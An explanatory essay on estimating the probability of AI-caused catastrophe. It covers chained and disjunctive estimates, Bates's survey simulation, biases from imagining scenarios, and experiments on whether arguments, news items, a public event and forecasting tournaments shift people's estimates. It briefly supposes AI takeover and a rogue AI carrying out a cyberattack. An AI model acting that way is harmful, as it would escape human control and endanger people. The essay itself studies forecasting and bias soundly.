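The error comes from giving each step 50% without supposing that the earlier steps happened, not from multiplying the probabilities. Once the first step has happened, AI is 90% likely to be the hard kind, so the second step should get 82%. If the second step happens too, the third should get 89%.

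People may also avoid very high probabilities because they don't want to sound overconfident, so every extra step lowers the total. And a chain leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who gave the fallacy its name, advises against this style of reasoning altogether in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agrees that the risk is at least 5% but considers that figure much too low. Eli Lifland argues in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that people could underestimate the risk if they ask whether humanity avoids one catastrophe instead of whether it reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

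*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing dangers can push an estimate up. Ten independent dangers at 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one happens. If the true figure for each is 2%, the chance is only 18%. Someone who avoids very low probabilities because they sound complacent will therefore reach a high total just by thinking of more dangers. Listing ways to survive has the opposite bias, since each one added lowers P(doom).

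In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman defends chains as a forecasting tool. Yudkowsky had cited Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of whether cryonics would work as a ridiculous example of the fallacy. Kaufman replies that people have little basis for estimating something large and uncertain directly, and that a model at least makes them think through the steps. Carlsmith adds that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong.

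Evidence on the size of this effect is limited. Carlsmith also tried a chain of only three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak test, as Carlsmith admits, because someone who has spent months on six premises already knows what answer to expect. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates's entry in a 2022 essay contest, provides a better one. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about the chance that out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe if human-level AI was invented. Asked directly, they gave an average of 23.2%. Their average answers to six separate steps multiplied to 18.7%. For the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The chain's results were only about a fifth to a quarter lower than the direct answers. However, respondents answered both ways in the same survey, so they could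 have adjusted one answer to fit the other.

Engineers have long combined both kinds of reasoning. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe how a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors used fault trees, which start from a disaster and trace its causes backwards. Gates in the tree show whether several failures have to occur together (an "and" gate) or any one is enough (an "or" gate). The study also used event trees, which start from a first failure and branch forwards, much like a scenario set. A Bayesian network can also include causes that affect several events, such as how hard AI is to control. These methods work best when people can list the possible failures in advance, which Jackson and colleagues say isn't the case for advanced AI. They add that experts struggle to give well-calibrated numbers for a Bayesian network.

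Splitting a scenario into narrower ones doesn't by itself change the total risk. If the open race is split into races with two rivals and races with many, the total stays at 16.4% as long as the two probabilities add up to 50% and the weighted average of their risks is still 20%. The person still has to judge the risk in each scenario, perhaps with a chain or a list of dangers, and listing scenarios can itself change how likely they seem.

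### When the steps themselves are uncertain

Bates, who has a background in health economics and posts online as Froolow, was less interested in the 18.7% than in how respondents disagreed. To study this, Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate the chance that humanity is alone in the universe. A computer picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, and multiplied the six answers. It did this 5,000 times, and Bates treated each result as the risk in one possible world.

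About half of these worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. The results are lopsided because the probabilities are multiplied, so one low probability keeps the product low however high the others are. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise it. If the method is sound, most of the danger is in a minority of worlds, and it would be very useful to know whether ours is one of them.

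Bates's headline estimate of 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds across the simulated worlds, was much more controversial. To calculate a geometric mean, you multiply n numbers and take the nth root, which gives very small numbers much more influence than an ordinary average does. Commenters on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, calculated that the ordinary average of the same results was 9.65%.

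One of them gave an example in which a person's chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. They should expect to win 25% of the time, so they should accept a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 9%, which would lead them to refuse the bet. Another commenter noticed that 7.6% of Bates's worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7%, so the total risk can't be 1.6%.

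The critics are right about P(doom), because the law of total probability uses an ordinary average, and uncertainty about the steps doesn't lower it. When the computer draws a value for each step independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. The 18.7% figure was higher than 9.65% mainly because Bates had also used geometric means of odds for the individual steps, where most answers were high.

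Some people do defend geometric means as a way to pool several forecasters' estimates of the same event. Bates mildly preferred them here, but replied that the choice mattered less than the spread of results, and gave the example of a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire. The owner learns from a builder that a bad electrician wired some of the houses in the area, and that those have a 50% risk while the others have 1%. The owner should still use 10% to price this year's insurance, but should also find out at once whether that electrician wired the house.

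However, the simulated worlds probably don't resemble the two kinds of house. They differ because respondents disagree, and the random draws mix optimists' answers with pessimists'. Suppose one respondent gives every step 90% and another gives every step 10%. Their totals are 53% and almost zero, which average 26.6%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the average to 1.6%, because it makes the same error as treating the steps of a chain as unrelated. If real respondents are even somewhat consistent in their optimism or pessimism, Bates's method makes the average risk too low and very dangerous worlds too rare.

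Any bias in the chain also biases the result. A commenter predicted that the same survey, run on a list of alternative dangers, would have given far higher numbers that were just as unreliable. Bates agreed that uncertainty about the structure needed a separate study, but had found only one model of AI risk with probabilities for every step, Carlsmith's, along with ten reviewers' versions of it.

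Someone using scenarios can keep the useful part of Bates's idea by breaking each conditional risk into the cases it averages. The 20% for the open race might be the average of a 38% risk if AI is hard to control and a 2% risk if it is easy, with the two equally likely. P(doom) is still 16.4%. But if the person then learned that AI was hard to control, raising the open-race figure to 38% would bring P(doom) to 25.4%, before they changed any other figure in the table.

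## How imagining a scenario distorts its probability

The calculation behind the 16.4% takes each scenario's weight as given. But people have to describe a scenario, and usually picture it, before judging how likely it is, and psychologists have found since the 1970s that this can change their judgment. Thinking about a scenario in detail usually makes it seem more likely, although some kinds of detail make it seem less likely.

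### Support for a description

The best-known theory of these effects comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994). They propose that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. For a description A and its alternative Ā, the judged probability is

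P(A, Ā) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(Ā)],

where s stands for support. Unpacking A, which means replacing it with a list of the ways it could happen, tends to increase s(A). The list can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, and it makes the others more prominent.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that for one person "war between great powers" has a support of 2 and "no such war" has a support of 8. The person judges the probability of war to be 2/10, or 20%. Listing scenarios can change this estimate even though the person learns nothing new about the world. If listing ways a war could start doubles its support to 4, the probability rises to 4/12, or 33%. If the person instead lists ways peace could last and the support for peace rises from 8 to 12, the probability of war falls to 2/14, or 14%.

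In Tversky and Koehler's original example, students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen American death had a natural cause at 58% on average. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average estimates added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the single estimate averaged 32%, while the separate estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%.

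More than 90% of American deaths have natural causes, so unpacking brought one estimate closer to the truth and took the other further away. Someone whose estimate rises after they list the routes to a catastrophe may therefore have corrected an oversight or exaggerated the risk, and the size of the rise doesn't show which. Tversky and Koehler also found that the effect was weaker when people judged frequencies, which is a reason to ask how many of 1,000 imagined futures contain a war as well as how likely a war is.

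### Searching for a missing hunter

The effect also occurs among people who assign probabilities as part of their work. In *Cognition in the woods*, Hill (2012) tested 32 men experienced in planning searches for missing people. Each looked at a map for a fictional case of a deer hunter missing in Nova Scotia and judged how likely the hunter was to be inside or outside a marked search area. Half then judged five segments of the area one at a time, and the other half judged five ways the hunter could have left it. Finally, everyone judged again how likely he was to be inside or outside the area.

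The planners who had considered the exits raised their average probability for "outside" from 19% to 22%, while those who had considered the segments lowered it from 16% to 14%. The difference between these changes was statistically significant but small, and only 11 of the 32 planners became more confident in the possibility they had unpacked. Eight of those 11 were among the 16 most experienced, so experience did not appear to prevent the effect.

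The separate judgments were much further off. The planners who had given "outside" 19% then gave the five exits a total of 72% on average, which would mean that the hunter had probably left the area. When Hill asked again about "outside" as a whole, they said 22%. They may have been trying to stay consistent with their first answer, but a fresh judgment of the whole still looks like a useful check on any total built by adding up parts.

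We can't tell whether 22% was a better estimate than 19%, because the hunter didn't exist. Hill notes that when a search takes too long, the most common reason is that the person had left the search area and the planners were slow to look beyond it. Thinking about how someone might have left could therefore correct a real bias, but it could also make planners abandon the right area too soon.

Support theory predicts that people's probabilities for a description and its negation will add up to 100%, as Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues explain in their study of physicians' judgments. With more than two possibilities, the total can be much higher. Hill reports that the physicians' probabilities for the possible outcomes of a hypothetical heart patient added up to 164% on average. Someone estimating AI risk can likewise say "20% war, 80% no war", do the same for each of the other scenarios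 without any obvious mistake, and end up with five probabilities that total far more than 100%.

### Imagining an outcome

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a leading college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but it didn't affect their predictions of the team's record.

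Some students also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, which made no further difference. Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event as likely when it is easy to bring to mind.

These effects can occur even when people know that a story is invented. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an earlier experiment in which people read psychiatric case histories and explained why the patient might later have, for example, committed suicide. They came to think the event more likely, although they knew it was hypothetical. In another study, people who had explained an invented social theory remained more confident in it a week later.

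Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) instead proposes that people imagine or explain an outcome by temporarily assuming it is true and seeing how well it fits what they know. While they do this, they look for and interpret evidence in ways that favor the outcome over the alternatives. If so, any task that requires people to treat a possibility as true should increase their confidence in it.

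This is a problem for anyone estimating conditional risks, because judging the risk in a great-power conflict requires supposing that the conflict has happened. If Koehler is right, doing so will make the conflict itself seem more likely. It is therefore safer to write down the weights of all five scenarios before thinking about the danger in any of them, and to change a weight later only for a reason one can state.

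Judgments about very unlikely events may be especially sensitive to what people can picture. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes two experiments in which mock jurors judged a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence. They gave the claim more weight when the wording of the statistic made it easy to imagine other people who would match. Some of the wording changes that influenced the jurors were logically irrelevant. The advice to think in terms of 1,000 futures therefore carries a risk, because someone who pictures the 164 catastrophes among them may give those futures too much weight.

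### Stories that seem likelier than their endings

At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group judged the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group judged the chance that both this suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland would happen that year. The typical estimate (the geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

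This can't be right, because every future that contains both events also contains the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call the mistake the conjunction fallacy. Each analyst saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves, but people also make the mistake when they see both. Asked about a man chosen at random from a health survey, 58% of students thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to different men, only 29% made the error. The added detail was most persuasive when it helped to explain the outcome.

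Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together, and that the first judgment influences the second. In the example scenario set, the risk of existential catastrophe given a great-power conflict is 30%, but the probability of both is only 3%. Someone who reads a gripping story about such a war leading to catastrophe and estimates how likely the whole story is may give an answer close to 30%. Estimating the probability of the conflict and the conditional risk separately, then multiplying them, is a good defence against this error.

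Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using scenarios as the main way to judge probabilities, partly because stories favour outcomes that result from a series of likely steps. An outcome that can happen in many ways, each unlikely, is hard to tell as a story and easy to underestimate. The remainder in the scenario set is an outcome of this kind, and so are many of the ways a race could end without a catastrophe.

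### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political experts' forecasts for almost 20 years and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He divided the experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many smaller ones. Foxes were generally better forecasters, but they were worse than hedgehogs at keeping their probabilities consistent when they worked through scenarios.

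In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes a study in which experts judged, around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 100%. They then judged many futures that were more specific, combining election results for the separatist party, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. The probabilities now added up to 158% on average, and the foxes' to 209%.

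Tetlock ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy. According to Econlib (2006), the scenarios led experts to raise their probabilities for events that then didn't happen, and foxes who specialised in the country concerned were the most affected. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss unfamiliar possibilities, which protected them here. Foxes usually benefit from taking many possibilities seriously, but this can become a problem when they consider a long list of detailed ones.

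The totals above 100% are stronger evidence of distortion than the loss of accuracy, because a total of 209% is wrong whatever happens to Canada. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made a break-up seem more likely was bound to reduce accuracy. The separatists lost Quebec's 1995 referendum by only about one percentage point, and if they had won, the same exercise might have appeared to improve accuracy.

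The people most likely to estimate P(doom) from scenarios tend, like these experts, to know the subject well and to be open to strange possibilities, but neither quality seems to prevent the error.

### When more detail makes an event seem less likely

Some kinds of detail lower probability estimates, so a person can't correct for the effect of detail by simply lowering every estimate that came from a detailed scenario. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked 162 students questions such as how likely it was that Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves stuffed animals, hated some types of pets. Across all the questions, the average answer was 56% when no example was named, 57% when the question named a typical example ("tarantulas or some other types of pets"), and 45% when it named an untypical one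 ("horses or some other types of pets").

Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, also found that naming typical examples of a category did not change how likely people judged it to be, while naming untypical ones made it seem less likely. They propose that people interpret a general description by thinking of its typical cases. An untypical example can draw attention away from those cases, and if the example seems unlikely, the whole category seems less likely.

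In four experiments with 1,115 people, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, found that people gave an event a higher probability when its description listed varied examples rather than similar ones. One question asked about a businessman travelling to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki, or some other European city", while another version listed Warsaw, Budapest and Prague. By the same reasoning, people may give great-power conflict a higher probability when its description mentions Taiwan, a cyberattack on a data centre and a clash in the Baltic than when it mentions three different incidents around Taiwan, even though both descriptions cover every possible war.

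Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski even say that the basic unpacking effect, the effect of adding examples to a description that people then judge as a whole, is "not a robust phenomenon". Tetlock's experts and the students who estimated causes of death judged each part separately, and the total grew. Hill's planners did both, and their estimates were 72% for the sum of the exits and 22% for the whole. The evidence that people overestimate when they judge many parts separately and add up the answers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that any list of examples makes an event seem more likely.

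Attaching probabilities to the parts of a scenario can also make the whole scenario seem less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor, in *The Unlikelihood Effect* (2022), told people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching a new infection from flea bites. Participants then rated how likely infection seemed on an unnumbered slider, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100.

| What people read, besides the 58% | Average position of the slider |
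|---|---|
| One kind of flea causes the infection | 56 |
| Seven kinds of flea cause it | 61 |
| Seven kinds of flea cause it, each with its own probability (8%, for example) | 48 |

In another experiment, a medicine caused headaches in 70% of people through one protein. Adding a second protein that caused headaches in a further 0.001% made headaches seem less likely, although it raised their actual probability. Karmarkar and Kupor argue that small numbers make people think about how the outcome might not happen, and that people then combine the parts in a way closer to averaging than adding.

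The participants already knew the total, so this is mainly evidence about how people read a finished estimate. In the example scenario set, no scenario contributes more than 10 of the 16.4 percentage points of risk, so each looks less alarming than the total. Someone who sees only the breakdown may therefore worry too little, while someone who reads five catastrophe stories without numbers may worry too much.

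### What rescaling can and can't correct

Assigning the weights in sequence, starting with war, always produces a total of 100%, so the total can't reveal an exaggeration. To look for one, a person can judge each scenario separately, as a yes-or-no question, preferably on different days and without looking at the earlier answers.

Suppose they give the open race 55%, great-power conflict 20%, partial coordination 35%, verified limits 20% and the remainder 10%. These invented figures add up to 140%. With the same illustrative conditional risks as before, they give

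0.55 × 20% + 0.20 × 30% + 0.35 × 10% + 0.20 × 4% + 0.10 × 10% = 22.3%.

This isn't a meaningful probability, because the weights add up to 140%. The obvious fix is to divide each weight by 1.4, which brings the total to 100% and reduces the risk to 15.9%.

That is close to the original 16.4%, but only because two errors nearly cancel out. The weight on the open race has fallen from 50% to 39%, and the weight on great-power conflict has risen from 10% to 14%. War now accounts for 27% of the total risk instead of 18%, so a person deciding what to work on could be misled even though the total has barely changed.

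Rescaling divides every weight by the same number, so the ratios between them don't change. If the person exaggerated every scenario by the same proportion, rescaling restores the original weights. If they exaggerated a vivid scenario more than the others, its weight will still be too high. The table shows three sets of judgments that each add up to 140%. Without exaggeration, the weights in each set would have been 50%, 10%, 25%, 10% and 5%.

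| | All scenarios exaggerated equally | The judgments above | Only war exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Open race | 70% | 55% | 50% |
| B. Great-power conflict | 14% | 20% | 50% |
| C. Partial coordination | 35% | 35% | 25% |
| D. Verified limits | 14% | 20% | 10% |
| E. Remainder | 7% | 10% | 5% |
| Risk before rescaling | 23.0% | 22.3% | 28.4% |
| Risk after rescaling | 16.4% | 15.9% | 20.3% |

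The total is 140% in every column, so the person can't use it to work out which of these mistakes they have made. Tetlock's experts had this problem in practice. Collins reports that when they had to adjust their probabilities to add up to 100%, the foxes tended not to return to their original answers, and their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs'. Hill makes the same point about search-planning software, which can correct a total but not the exaggeration that produced it.

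Careless errors, like vivid stories, can push a person's total above 100%. An estimate for a 5% scenario can be 20 points too high but not 20 points too low, so random errors tend to inflate estimates for unlikely scenarios. Rescaling the total to 100% doesn't fix this, because it shrinks the estimates for likely and unlikely scenarios by the same proportion.

It is better to treat the excess as a reason to revisit the judgments. The person in the example rated war more than a third as likely as an open race (20% against 55%). They can ask whether they believe that comparison, and what evidence apart from the story supports it. The rule of succession gave about 11% for a war by the end of 2035, and that figure doesn't depend on how well anyone can imagine the war. If neither the risk of sabotage nor anything else they know explains the difference between 11% and 20%, they should lower the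 weight of war before rescaling.

### Giving safe outcomes equal detail

Another remedy is to make the alternatives just as easy to imagine. Hirt and Markman asked people to explain either one hypothetical outcome or two before judging what would happen. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias towards the first, even when the two weren't opposites, apparently because it led people to consider further possibilities on their own. The effect depended on whether the second outcome seemed plausible, so adding a happy ending that readers find implausible probably won't help.

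A scenario set that includes a page about how a war over AI begins also needs a page of similar quality about how the great powers avoid one. The page on peace should include specific events, such as a crisis that two governments settle over the phone or a sabotage plan that a president rejects. It will probably be harder to write, since stories about things that don't happen tend to be dull. Equal detail doesn't imply equal probability, and someone who reads both pages may still conclude that war is likely.

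Conditional risks need the same treatment. In the example, the open race has a 20% risk of catastrophe, so a person who has written only about a race that kills everyone has described only the less likely outcome. They could also describe a race in which AI systems turn out to be easy to control, and another in which a damaging accident makes developers more careful, before deciding whether 20% still seems right.

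The order in which a person imagines outcomes may also affect the estimate. Hill suggests that half of a planning team could start with the search area and the other half with the ways out of it. One person could imitate this by starting with the dangerous outcomes the first time and with the safe ones a few weeks later. If the two attempts give 24% and 11%, the difference is a rough measure of how much the estimate depends on which outcomes the person imagined first.

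## Experiments on whether arguments about AI change people's estimates

Researchers have tested arguments about AI risk directly by asking people for an estimate, giving them something to read, watch or debate, and asking again. Audiences who heard mainly the case for worry raised their estimates by between one and eleven points on average. Forecasters who spent weeks or months arguing with people who disagreed with them changed their estimates little compared with the size of their disagreement.

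### Eleven short arguments

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes how AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 in the largest. Each person first estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, will cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was and estimated the probability again.

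In the largest round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3 points, a small change compared with the overall average of 24% (the median was 11%). The rise may be due to chance. Among 500 people, those percentages mean that about 100 raised their estimate and 75 lowered it. If everyone who changed their answer had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

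One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third from last at raising estimates, though third for how compelling people found it. So a rise in estimates after a real argument may have little to do with its content. Some people probably forgot their first answer, since people changed their answers more often when they used a slider, which makes it hard to hit the same number twice. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

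In the first round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Of the 40 people who took part, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Chance would produce a split as uneven as 21 to 7 only about 1% of the time, so this fall is better supported than the later rise, despite the small sample. But AI Impacts didn't assign people at random to see the counterarguments. It compared one round with another, and the rounds may have differed in other ways. A commenter suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, and wondered whether that would just reverse the direction again. If it did, the poll results would mostly reflect which side's arguments people read last.

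An appeal to expert opinion did worst. Another commenter pointed out that it gave 5% as an example of what experts believe. After reading that, someone who trusts experts has good reason to lower an estimate of 24% or raise an estimate of 1%. Averaging the two changes can hide that both people found the argument persuasive.

The argument closest to conflict and cooperation was among the least effective at raising estimates. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* summarises it as the claim that competition can lead to results nobody wants, as when high stakes push well-meaning rivals into risky strategies, and that AI will make such competition more intense. The argument names no countries, companies or events, so this result is weak evidence about how a detailed scenario of a war over AI would affect estimates. The arguments that raised estimates most included two about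 what people might do with AI: that some people, given far more power, would choose a future others consider catastrophic, and that AI would help people build other dangerous technologies. With only about 45 people per argument in the main round, the whole ranking could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

### News stories and headlines

Estimates changed more after people saw real journalism. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of such risks, showed 350 Americans one of seven news items about AI, with 50 people per item. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction rose after every item, by between about 4 and 11 points. The largest increase followed a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky that called for shutting down AI development.

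The organisation describes no control group, a serious gap given how well an irrelevant argument about music did. The organisation suggests that people respond more to outlets they trust, but a Fox News video about the White House's response to AI concerns raised the average by about 8 points, as much as an item from the much more trusted *Economist* on stopping AI from going rogue. The outlets also covered different stories, so the comparison can't separate the effect of trust from that of content.

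*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments, with control groups, on 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news stories in a single style so that the texts would differ only in content.

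The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points. Relative to the length of the scale, that rise is about half as large as the five-point one, and it wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

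Participants were randomly assigned headlines, so this is the best evidence that reading about existential risk can itself change how people see it. It is poor evidence about P(doom), though. The capability question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" an outcome, and Hoes and Gilardi acknowledge that it may have mixed up likelihood and impact. A quarter-point change on such a scale cannot be converted into a change in probability.

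They mainly wanted to find out whether talk of extinction distracts people from present problems such as bias and misinformation, and they found no consistent sign that it does. Campaigners have a different worry, which Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) set out in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* after testing messages on 1,063 people. They argue that extinction stories haven't produced lasting public mobilisation and that concern rises when messages are about jobs or mental health. A scenario can therefore raise someone's estimate without making them more likely to act on it.

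### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 about 180 people attended a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

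*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people whose answers changed, 29 went up and 6 went down. People who knew less about the subject beforehand moved more:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
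|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One of the paper's two authors, Kestin and Soares, was also the speaker whose persuasiveness it measures. The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Kestin and Soares concede that some attendees may have raised their estimates because they felt they were expected to. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or skip the second one, the average change is too high. The survey also used seven ranges of probability, which the analysis replaced with their midpoints, so a move from 59% to 61% would have counted as a rise of 20 points.

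The experts' fall comes from two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better placed to appreciate the counterarguments, but the experts may also have heard all the arguments before. Familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates before the event, which is more puzzling. If hearing the case for AI risk permanently raised estimates by about ten points, people who had already heard a great deal about it should have arrived with higher estimates than newcomers. The effect may fade, or the only newcomers who chose to attend may have been those who were already worried. The organisers also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds may have felt that they had known very little.

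*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. As with the similar result among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, the more worried experts may have been concerned before they read about AI safety.

The audience's average confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates rose tended to gain confidence too. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but the research on imagined outcomes suggests that people grow more confident in almost any possibility they spend time treating as true.

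The survey asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so it measured something close to their estimate of the risk of doom given an open race. In the illustrative scenario set, where an open race has a 50% probability, a 6.4-point rise in that estimate would add only 3.2 points to overall P(doom). The talk might also have changed people's views on whether governments will step in, but the survey didn't ask about that.

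### Forecasters who argued for months

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 forecasters debated for four months. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers gave most of the prize money for persuading other participants, accurately forecasting intermediate events such as a limited nuclear exchange, and correctly guessing what other people would forecast, rather than for forecasting extinction. Even so, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views.

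They consider this puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if the participants were looking for evidence that they had been right. People can look for such evidence more comfortably on questions that won't resolve for decades. In support, Karger and colleagues note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

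Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, gives a less psychological explanation, quoted in Astral Codex Ten. The tournament had 59 questions, and the organisers asked everyone to concentrate on at least 15 of them, which left little time for AI. McCluskey didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look at it closely enough to see why he disagreed.

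Spending more time on the pace of AI progress might not have changed superforecasters' estimates much. After the tournament, the organisers asked them to suppose that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, and their median estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 rose only from 0.38% to 1%. The organisers went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most still didn't want to change their answers.

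After reading the results, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, lowered his own estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 33% to between 20% and 25%. He thought the sceptics' arguments were bad, but he deferred to people with good track records.

The Forecasting Research Institute removed some of McCluskey's obstacles in its later project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023, 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it spent eight weeks on that subject alone. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were domain experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Their main task was to find cruxes, but the organisers also recorded how their estimates changed.

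The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The project counted only extinction or a collapse that left a tiny population or economy for at least a million years, so an AI takeover that left billions of people comfortable but powerless would not have counted.

Whether the two sides converged depends on how you measure it. The gap shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates, but each group's median moved by a fifth of its starting value. Persuasion doesn't explain all of this movement. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4, so they might have made the same change without talking to any sceptics.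 In terms of the scenario set, they had probably shifted some probability from the open race to coordination, or decided that a race had become less dangerous.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle to agreement. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The sceptics also put little trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. A detailed scenario of an AI catastrophe closely resembles such an argument, so it may have the least effect on the people whose estimates are lowest. These participants were an extreme case, though, because the organisers picked them for how strongly they disagreed.

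### What players take away from a game

Role-play might change people's estimates even where debate doesn't, because players have to make the decisions that lead to a war or a treaty. In the game Intelligence Rising, which is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, players usually run two governments and two technology companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention completed evaluations of the game's effect on players, but leave the results for a later publication. Their findings are the reflections of three facilitators, not players' estimates before and after a game.

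Even good before-and-after figures would be hard to interpret. In the few games where the teams agree to slow AI down or develop it jointly, at least one team usually breaks the agreement in secret. Dice then typically decide whether the most advanced AI is safe. The facilitators helped design the game and acknowledge that this pushes its stories in particular directions. A player whose P(doom) rose from 10% to 20% might have learned how fragile treaties are or only absorbed the designers' assumptions.

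RAND has run a similar exercise about a cyberattack that might be the work of a rogue AI. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues report that participants doubted current capabilities would be enough to respond. Participants prioritized faster analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a response plan written in advance. They could have chosen these priorities without changing their estimates of the risk.

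### Conflict against cooperation

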